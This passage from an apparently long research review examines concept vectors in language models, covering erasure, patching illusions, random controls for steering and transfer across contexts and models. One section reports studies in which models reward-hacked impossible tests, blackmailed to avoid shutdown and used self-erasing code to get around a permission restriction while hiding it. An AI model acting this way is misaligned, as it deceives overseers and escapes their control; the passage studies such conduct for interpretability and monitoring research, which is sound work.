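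Removing the mean difference would set every first number to 0. That also erases truth, but it discards the first number's information about formality. The average squared change is 4, compared with 2.7 for LEACE. A smaller change makes a better test of necessity because it leaves fewer other explanations for any loss in performance.

*LEACE* justifies the test by arguing that a model cannot use a concept if its hidden states contain no information about it. But LEACE removes only the information that linear classifiers can detect. Later layers are nonlinear and might recover the concept from what remains. They can also use attention to copy it from earlier positions. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn.

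Another gap, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, is that LEACE makes the groups' averages equal over the whole data set but not necessarily within each part of it. For example, true and false statements about cities could still have different averages if an opposite difference among statements about animals cancels this one out.

Erasure can also remove information about other concepts. If true statements in the data are more formal than false ones, the mean difference contains some formality, and LEACE removes that too. A loss in performance would then show only that the model uses information about truth, formality or both.

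### Pathways that the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can create an effect instead of revealing one. They studied activation patching, which copies a vector from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Researchers often copy only the score along one direction *v*:

new *h*_B = *h*_B + (*v*·*h*_A − *v*·*h*_B) *v*

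Even if the output for prompt B then resembles the output for prompt A, the model may not use *v* to distinguish the prompts.

Suppose that prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Later layers don't use the first number, so it is disconnected. The second number would affect them, but it is dormant because it is 0 for both prompts. With *v* = (1, 1)/√2, the scores are 0.71 and −0.71, so patching adds 1.41 × *v* = (1, 1) to prompt B's vector and produces (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is now 1. Copying the whole vector from prompt A would have left the second number at 0 and the output unchanged. The patch turned a real difference in the disconnected number into a change in the dormant one.

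Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a model that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The direction was inside a feed-forward network and seemed to represent the positions of the names, although earlier research had found that this network contributes almost nothing to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) quotes their figures. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the network's whole output increased it by 8%.

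Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole vector can provide a useful warning, but it can't settle whether the model uses the concept. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues validated by other means also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector. It also notes a 2024 reply by Wu and others, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

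Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than the inside of a feed-forward network, where later computation ignores many directions. That would make the illusion less of a concern for steering vectors, which researchers usually add to the residual stream. Using the mean difference also helps, because a dormant number has the same average for both groups and so contributes nothing to it. In the example, the mean difference is (2, 0), and adding it would correctly have no effect.

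A probe lacks this protection. In the truth example, it gave a weight of −0.8 to a number whose average was the same for true and false statements. Vectors that researchers optimise for their effect on the output are the most likely to act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because training doesn't restrict how they produce that effect. Keeping the change small is not enough to prevent this. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a patch can activate a dormant pathway without being longer than the natural difference between two hidden states.

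Tests of necessity can fail in the opposite way. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when an intervention changes the usual ones. Removing a concept may then seem harmless even though the model normally uses it.

### The emotion-preference experiment

Sofroniew and colleagues' preference experiment is the fullest test of an averaged vector, because it compares natural variation with steering for the same vectors. They wrote a list of 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful and social to aversive and unsafe. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and compared its scores for "A" and "B" as the next token. They turned the results into an Elo rating for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets"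 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583.

In separate prompts, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion scores at the tokens describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, the Elo rating had a correlation of −0.74 with the "hostile" score and 0.71 with the "blissful" score.

The researchers then split the activities into two groups of 32 and added an emotion vector at the tokens for one group only. The "blissful" vector raised Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that used to win half its comparisons against an equally rated one would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

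The experiment was repeated with 35 emotion vectors, chosen to include both positive and negative correlations with preference. The more strongly a vector's natural scores correlated with preference, the more adding the vector changed preference (*r* = 0.85).

The experiment supports three of the four claims to different degrees:

- **Readability.** The vectors had already picked out the intended emotion in 12 prompts that implied it without naming it.
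- **Natural prediction.** The correlations support this for these activities. But the activities include extremes such as fraud, so a high "hostile" score might reflect harmful content that the model has learned to avoid.
- **Sufficiency.** The changes in Elo are direct evidence, although the push was strong. Its length was half that of an average hidden state, at several layers, compared with a twentieth in some of the same researchers' other experiments.
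- **Necessity.** The experiment adds vectors and does not erase any, so it leaves this claim untested. Erasing "blissful" alone might have little effect, because similar vectors such as the one for joy would remain.

The correlation of 0.85 is the most informative result. If the vectors worked only through dormant pathways, we would not expect their steering effects to match their natural correlations. General disturbance also can't explain why equally strong steering raised some ratings and lowered others. But the emotion vectors differ mainly in pleasantness, and that difference alone could produce the whole pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model uses pleasantness than that it uses bliss in particular.

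Other experiments in the same paper suggest that specific emotions matter too. In one, the model had to write code that passed impossible tests, and it sometimes resorted to reward hacking, which here means passing the tests by a trick instead of solving the task. Increasing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% of attempts to 70%. The same change for the "calm" vector lowered it from about 65% to 10%. In another experiment, the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, which pleasantness alone does not explain.

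### Emotions or situations?

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the same results could arise if the model instead represents situations, such as having few options left or being monitored. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories would partly align with the representations of those situations. Adding the "desperate" vector would then change the model's behaviour because the vector resembles the representation of "running out of options".

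Peiris draws on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report in which Anthropic describes its tests of a later model. Several of its findings seem awkward for the emotional explanation:

- Positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely, while negative ones made them less likely. Yet desperation, a negative emotion, rose before reward hacking.
- Vectors for "paranoia", an emotional state, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect on destructive actions. Both might put the model into a situation that calls for care.
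- When the model faced a proof that it could not complete, its "desperate" score rose, then fell once it settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a final proof that was wrong.

Peiris also uses the original paper's finding that adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking without visible desperation in the text, while subtracting the "calm" vector increased it and produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

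The main test that Peiris proposes uses episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, it used self-erasing code to get around a restriction on its permissions. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, including ones for concealment and strategic manipulation, but reported no emotion scores. If the emotion scores are flat while the concealment features are active, the emotion vectors don't capture what matters in these episodes. If the two move together, the emotional explanation is better supported. A second test would apply the autoencoder features to the reward-hacking episodes and check whether those linked to hacking become active before the "desperate" score rises.

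Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have reported running these tests. The first test would be valuable for monitoring, since flat scores would mean that emotion vectors can miss dangerous behaviour. It would not show whether desperation drives reward hacking, because the two behaviours could have different causes. The second test is also less decisive than Peiris suggests, because features for the situation would become active first even if the situation made the model represent desperation and this representation then led to hacking.

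The failed proof is also weaker evidence than it looks, because satisfaction over a wrong answer is odd only if the model represented the answer as wrong. A more direct test would be to erase the "desperate" direction while leaving the situational features intact, then erase those features while leaving the direction intact, and compare how much hacking remains in each case.

The objection is that the researchers' label may not describe what the model uses, even if the vectors influence behaviour. The same doubt applies to any concept vector built from texts that share a situation as well as the concept. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) raise a different question about the label. They compare the claim with what is known about how emotions work in biological systems, and ask what it would take for Claude's states to serve the same functions as human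 emotions. A model could use its concept of fear to predict what a frightened character will do without having a state that functions as fear does in humans.

### Why steering needs a random control

Because random pushes can also change a model's output, researchers need to measure how much more a concept vector does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* made this comparison for the "unknown" vector, with factual questions from a data set called PopQA. The table shows how many more of the models' errors became "I don't know", in percentage points, when the two directions had the same side effect:

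| Model | Uncertain errors, "unknown" vector | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, "unknown" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 | 2 |

The "unknown" vector had a much larger effect than a random direction in all three models. But in Qwen, the random direction produced almost a third of the vector's effect, so without this control a researcher would have overestimated the vector's contribution.

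When Sadeghi and Becker pushed harder along the random direction, that too affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. The gap between the two kinds of error therefore doesn't show that the vector acts on the model's sense of its own uncertainty. Uncertain answers seem to change under a push in any direction, though the vector produces more abstentions than the random direction for the same side effect.

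Models sometimes got a question wrong that they had answered correctly in another attempt. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11% of these errors in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while the random control direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. With only 33–71 such questions per model, these figures provide no evidence that the vector helps a model to recall facts.

A random control cannot confirm the label either. The model had already declined to answer 68–92% of the questions that Sadeghi and Becker labelled "unknown", so the mean difference mostly separates questions the model declines from questions it answers correctly. Adding it might make the model more likely to decline without changing any representation of what it knows.

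Researchers also have to choose which properties of a steering vector a random control vector should share. Xing and colleagues added emotion vectors while models processed photographs of faces, and compared them with random vectors of the same length. In one model, emotion vectors made from images raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by about 5 and lowered those of the other five emotions on average. Neither the random vectors nor vectors at a right angle to the emotion vector reproduced this pattern.

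Outperforming a random vector of the same length can be too easy a test, because models seem to suppress small changes in random directions. Preliminary experiments with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B gradually rotated hidden states in an early layer and measured how far the hidden states near the end of the model moved. Some rotations followed a mean difference, such as English to Mandarin or Python to Haskell, computed from 30 matched prompts on each side. Others followed random directions, computed as differences between the hidden states of unrelated web texts.

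Rotating the hidden states towards the mean differences produced a strong response at much smaller angles than rotating them towards random directions. The pattern also held with vector addition instead of rotation, and with KL divergence in the output as the measure. In Qwen, a rotation of about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, and the internal response peaked at a similar angle.

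This suggests that later layers respond specially to some mean differences, which a high AUROC cannot show. One possible explanation is that models correct small random errors in their hidden states but not changes in meaningful features. But the experiments used only three broad contrasts, and a strong response does not show which property of Mandarin text the model responds to. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones in the same test, even though some autoencoder features steer well at later layers. A weak response to a small push therefore does not prove that a direction is useless.

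If models suppress small random changes to their hidden states, a random vector of the same length will often do almost nothing, and any meaningful vector will seem to have a large effect by comparison. Matching the vectors by side effect instead of length is a stricter test, because the random vector usually has to be longer to disrupt the model as much.

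## Does a vector found in one setting work in another?

Researchers usually want a concept vector to work on texts unlike those they computed it from. For example, a truth vector computed from statements about cities should also detect false answers to science questions. Transfer is often only partial, for two main reasons. The vector may have captured a confound in its training texts, or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts.

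### Two reasons for failure

Suppose hidden states have three numbers, and a researcher collects frightening and calm texts from two contexts:

| | Frightening | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | (1, 1, 3) | (−1, −1, 3) |
| News reports | (1, −1, −3) | (−1, 1, −3) |

The first number rises with fear in both stories and news reports. The second rises with fear in stories but falls with it in news reports. The third indicates only whether the text is a story or a news report.

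The mean difference is (2, 2, 0) within stories and (2, −2, 0) within news reports, so the two vectors are perpendicular. If the data contain equally many texts of all four kinds, the overall mean difference is (2, 0, 0), which is 45 degrees from both. Adding it to a calm story gives (1, −1, 3), where the second number still has its calm value. The overall mean difference matches neither context's vector, and more texts of the same kinds would not change that. If the first number did not vary, the two differences would cancel and the average would be zero.

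A confound in the training texts causes a different problem. Suppose that 95% of the frightening texts are stories and 95% of the calm ones are news reports. The mean difference becomes (2, 0, 5.4), which is 20 degrees from the direction that separates stories from reports but 76 degrees from the fear direction in either context. Its dot product is 14.2 with a calm story and −14.2 with a frightening report, so it misclassifies both. The vector classifies 95% of the training texts correctly, but it would get 95% wrong if those proportions were reversed.

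Computing a vector separately within each context helps tell the two problems apart. Averaging the two vectors gives (2, 0, 0) whatever the mix of texts, so the confound disappears. A low cosine between them suggests that the model encodes the concept differently in each context, although a confound present in only one context could also lower the cosine. The check also works only for contexts that the researcher has thought to label.

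### Steering that backfires

Steering can fail even when the new texts come from the same data set. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that steering with mean differences worked for some behaviours but not for others, and often pushed individual answers in the wrong direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using the same 36 data sets and 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

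Each data set tests one behaviour or attitude with questions that have one matching and one non-matching answer. The researchers appended each answer to its question, recorded the hidden state at the answer token and subtracted one state from the other. They averaged 250 of these differences, added the average while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured the change in the log-odds of the matching answer.

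On average, steering moved answers in the intended direction, but about a third of individual answers moved the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets.

Braun and colleagues found two correlated properties of the training examples that predict how well steering works. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual difference vectors and their mean. The other is how well the mean difference separates the two groups of hidden states, measured as the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the within-group standard deviation. Data sets with high values had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

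Braun (2025), in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which extends this work, shows how the mean gets shorter when the individual differences point in different directions. The individual differences were about twice as long as their mean in the most steerable data sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a data set have the same length, their average cosine with the mean is 1 divided by this ratio. The typical cosine is then about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) in the most steerable data sets and below 0.25 (more than 75 degrees) in the least steerable ones.

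The experiments added each mean difference without rescaling it, which complicates the result. The vectors from data sets with low agreement were shorter, and that alone would make their effects smaller. Their shorter length would not explain why more answers moved the wrong way, so those answers are better evidence of a problem with the direction itself.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and some with worked examples. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosines of only 0.07–0.86 with one another, but they steered about equally well. Prompts with instructions greatly increased directional agreement. With some of them, a vector from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data for most behaviours. Yet the vectors from prompts with instructions did not steer more reliably,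 perhaps because the pairs' differences agreed mainly through the effect of the shared instruction. High agreement can indicate which behaviours are easy to steer, but raising it by rewriting the prompts doesn't make a behaviour easier to steer.

Separation along a trained probe can be misleading too. For one behaviour that was hard to steer, the two groups overlapped heavily along the mean difference but hardly at all along a logistic regression probe or the Fisher discriminant. The small overlap is unsurprising because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 hidden states used to train the classifiers. Each state has 4,096 numbers, so some direction will almost always separate the two groups. All these results come from one model and multiple-choice questions.

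### A shared direction and a residual for each context

In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), a method that addresses both confounds and differences in encoding. It requires training texts labelled with both concept and context. CARE learns one direction shared by all contexts and, for each context, a residual perpendicular to that direction. In the fear example, the shared direction would be (1, 0, 0) and the residuals (0, 1, 0) for stories and (0, −1, 0) for news reports.

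For a text from context *z*, CARE predicts the probability of the concept from

*w*·*h* + *r*_z·*h* + *b*

where *w* is the shared direction, *r*_z is the residual, both have length 1, and *b* is a constant. Training makes this sum predict the concept label. It can also require each residual to predict the label by itself, so that the residuals don't become irrelevant, and penalise a shared direction that works better in some contexts than in others. A researcher who doesn't know the context of a new text can use the shared direction alone.

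Karlekar and colleagues tested the method by training on texts in which context and concept were strongly linked, then changing the link. For grammatical number, 95% of the singular subjects were simple ("The boy") and 95% of the plural ones came with a relative clause. For harmful and harmless requests, the contexts were direct and disguised wording, with the same 95% link. For toxicity, the context was the group that a statement was about. In training, 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people, and in the shifted tests 65% were about one of seven other groups. The table shows accuracy in percent:

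| Concept and model | Test texts | Mean difference | Logistic regression | CARE, shared only | CARE, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 (layer 10) | Same link | 93.3 | 93.2 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Number, GPT-2 (layer 10) | Reversed link | 6.0 | 19.2 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Number, Gemma 2B | Same link | 93.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Number, Gemma 2B | Reversed link | 6.0 | 9.2 | 68.5 | 12.8 |
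| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | Same link | 94.7 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | Reversed link | 44.0 | 46.5 | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| Toxicity, Ministral 3B | Same mix of groups | 78.3 | 78.4 | 87.2 | 79.8 |
| Toxicity, Ministral 3B | Other mixes, average | 69.4 | 72.6 | 79.0 | 73.2 |

For grammatical number, the mean difference scored 93.3% when the test data had the same link between number and relative clauses as the training data, 50.0% when it had no link and 6.0% when the link was reversed. These scores were the same for every model and layer tested. A classifier that only detected relative clauses would score almost the same, and logistic regression did only slightly better. One of the two versions of CARE was significantly the most accurate method in 28 of the 30 combinations of concept, model, layer and test mix.

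The methods ranked differently on steering. The researchers pushed hidden states towards the opposite label and compared the probabilities of two continuations, such as "is" and "are". A version of CARE had the largest effect in 19 of the 30 cases, and the mean difference had the largest in the other 11. In GPT-2 with no link between context and number, the original verb form was still 22 times as likely as the opposite one after steering with logistic regression, and 2.2 times as likely with CARE's residual version. With the mean difference it was 0.72 times as likely, so the opposite form became more likely. The mean difference steered best here even though it detected number no better than chance. The test doesn't measure side effects, so some of this advantage may come from disturbing the model more.

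In Gemma, adding the residuals cut accuracy on the reversed link from 68.5% to 12.8%. Each residual probably predicted the same label for every text in its context, which works well in training when 95% of the texts in that context share that label.

The shared direction transferred better to new data. On five groups left out of the toxicity training data, it was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 comparisons. On a new set of harmful and harmless requests, it reached 79.7% in Gemma, versus 65.2% for the mean difference and 65.7% for logistic regression.

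CARE has an advantage because it uses context labels, which the mean difference and ordinary logistic regression don't use. Three other methods that use these labels to train a single direction did little better than logistic regression. But the main comparison leaves out the simplest remedy, computing a mean difference within each context and averaging the results, which would have removed the confound in the fear example.

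Karlekar and colleagues also suggest checking whether encoding differs between contexts by swapping the residuals and measuring how much accuracy falls. They tried this on artificial concepts added to real GPT-2 hidden states. Accuracy hardly changed when only the shared direction contained the concept, and fell sharply when the contexts had conflicting directions. These results support the check, but they do not show how far natural concepts such as toxicity differ between contexts.

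### Truth under negation, logic and question answering

Marks and Tegmark's truth directions transferred between subjects such as cities and Spanish vocabulary. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested a larger change in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

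From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements without negation. But at layers 4–10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. These probes may simply detect whether the city and the country belong together, and a match makes a negated statement false. Probes from the middle layers worked for both kinds of statement, so a researcher could avoid this confound by choosing a later layer.

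Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the model's limited capability. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in each of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and used only one layer per model, which was layer 12 or 13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues found that layer 12 is in the middle of the transition, where a direction that reverses under negation explains as much of the truth-related variance as one that doesn't. Some of the failures in that model may therefore come from the choice of layer.

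The probes also transferred from simple statements to pairs joined by "and" or "or", again by the 0.5 criterion. They did better with "and" on three of the topics. Bao and colleagues then applied them to two question-and-answer datasets, MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and TriviaQA. The probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU's own questions. Wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt hardly affected the probes, so their scores seem to reflect the final answer and not the prompt as a whole.

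The probe can be used to filter a model's answers. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the sampled answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. About one in five of the answers it rejected was also correct.

Transfer is weaker when the model has to work out whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A probe could therefore partly detect whether the five-city statements were true, but along a different direction. A probe trained on sums with one operation reached 0.96 on simple factual statements (at layer 25), but probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The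 researchers did not check whether the model could solve the harder problems. If it couldn't, its hidden states may contain no correct judgement for a probe to detect. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the scores.

Instructions can also change the direction a probe finds. When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?", the probe directions for simple factual statements were nearly perpendicular to those without the instruction. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. A low cosine between probes is weak evidence that the model represents truth differently, because probe weights also depend on variation unrelated to truth, which an instruction can change. In a direct test, probes trained without the instruction lost accuracy on prompts that included it, but for the simplest statements only at some layers.

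*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that some of a model's truth directions work in most domains, some work in only one, and others fall in between. Linear probes transferred well between most of the domains tested, including definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together still worked well, so a general direction exists even though training on one domain may not find it. A version of cosine similarity that accounts for how hidden states vary explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains. Domain-specific directions worked better for steering than general ones.

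### Averaging many probes and filtering out noise

To make a vector less dependent on accidents of its training sample, Zhao and colleagues trained 1,000 probes per concept, calculated the mean and variance of each weight across the probes, and drew new vectors from a Gaussian distribution with those values. For simplicity, they assumed that the weights vary independently. The original probes typically had cosines of 0.8–0.9 with one another, while vectors drawn from near the centre of the distribution had cosines above 0.93 and classified texts at least as well.

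They also steered Llama 2 7B to write joyful film reviews when asked for angry ones, and had GPT-4o rate the results. With each method at its best strength, the Gaussian method's average of vectors from near the centre was rated 2.98 for joyfulness, compared with 3.02 for a single probe trained on all the data and 1.80 for the mean difference. At these strengths, the Gaussian method's text was more fluent than the single probe's. The probe steered better than the mean difference here, but the test covered one concept in one model, and the researchers did not compare the methods at equal levels of side effects.

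The experiment tests the average of many probes more than a distribution of them. The researchers averaged the sampled vectors before steering, and an average over many samples is close to the centre however widely the samples are spread. If they averaged 1,000 vectors each time, as elsewhere in the study, the versions with narrow and wide sampling should have been almost identical. The best ratings for these versions still ranged from 2.46 to 2.98, so differences of this size may be noise, but the gap between these versions and the mean difference is larger.

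In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) remove features that seem irrelevant before they compute a vector. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into features, and proceed in four steps:

1. Compute each feature's average score for the positive texts and for the negative texts.
2. Keep the *k* features with the largest differences between the two averages, and set the scores of all others to zero.
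3. Rebuild every hidden state from the remaining features, and add back the part that the autoencoder could not reconstruct.
4. Compute a mean difference or train a probe on the rebuilt hidden states.

This has a limited effect on the mean difference. The original mean difference is the sum of all the features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by the difference in that feature's average score between the two groups, plus a remainder from the reconstruction error. The method drops only the terms with the smallest multipliers. It keeps any confound that differs strongly between the groups, because it selects features by that difference.

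The researchers tested six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy and corrigibility, with 50 prompts each. Success is the increase in the percentage of outputs that show the desired behaviour. Averaged over the six behaviours, the results were:

| Vector | Original | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 2,000 | *k* = 5,000 | *k* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
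| Linear probe | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

Zhao, Wu and colleagues report improvements for most behaviours, but they choose the best *k* separately for each one. With the same *k* for all behaviours, the mean difference improves by at most 3.7 percentage points, and the probe gets worse. Each behaviour is tested on only 50 prompts, so a single output changes its result by 2 percentage points. The evidence that filtering helps is weak for the mean difference and absent for the probe.

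Both methods address variation within a training set. Neither experiment tests whether the resulting vectors work better in a new context.

### Moving a vector to another model

Hidden states in two models can have different lengths, and their individual numbers have no shared meaning. To move a vector from model A to model B, a researcher first needs a map between them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits a linear map on 12,800 neutral texts that both models read:

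*h*_B ≈ *M* *h*_A + constant

A steering vector *v* is a difference between two hidden states, so the constant cancels and *v* becomes *Mv* in model B.

A probe needs the map in the opposite direction, because it has to turn model B's hidden states into scores. Let *N* be the matrix that predicts A's hidden states from B's. Then

*w*·*h*_A ≈ *w*·(*N* *h*_B) + constant = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*h*_B + constant

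where *N*ᵀ is *N* with its rows and columns exchanged. The probe weights in model B are therefore *N*ᵀ*w*.

In the toy data for fear, doubling the first number of every hidden state changed the probe weights from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1). If model B differs from model A only by this doubling, *N*ᵀ*w* gives the new weights. Applying *M* to the probe would give (2, −1), which would change the scores.

Sadeghi and Becker moved vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, in 12 transfers. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean differences, compared at the same level of side effects. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 transfers. For the concept "unknown", which marks questions that a model could not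 answer correctly, probes kept 89–96% and mean differences 30–79%.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and the original probes were near that limit. If a target model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 81% of the margin above chance reaches 0.87. The gap between the two groups relative to their spread has no upper limit, and by that measure the probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65–79%. This was still more than the mean difference kept in nine of the 12 transfers.

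Nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The transfers are also not independent, since they involve only three models.

Errors in the maps may explain part of the loss. The maps predicted 48–70% of the variance in the other model's hidden states on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A mean difference could therefore lose some of its effect because the map translates it inaccurately, even if both models use the concept in the same way.
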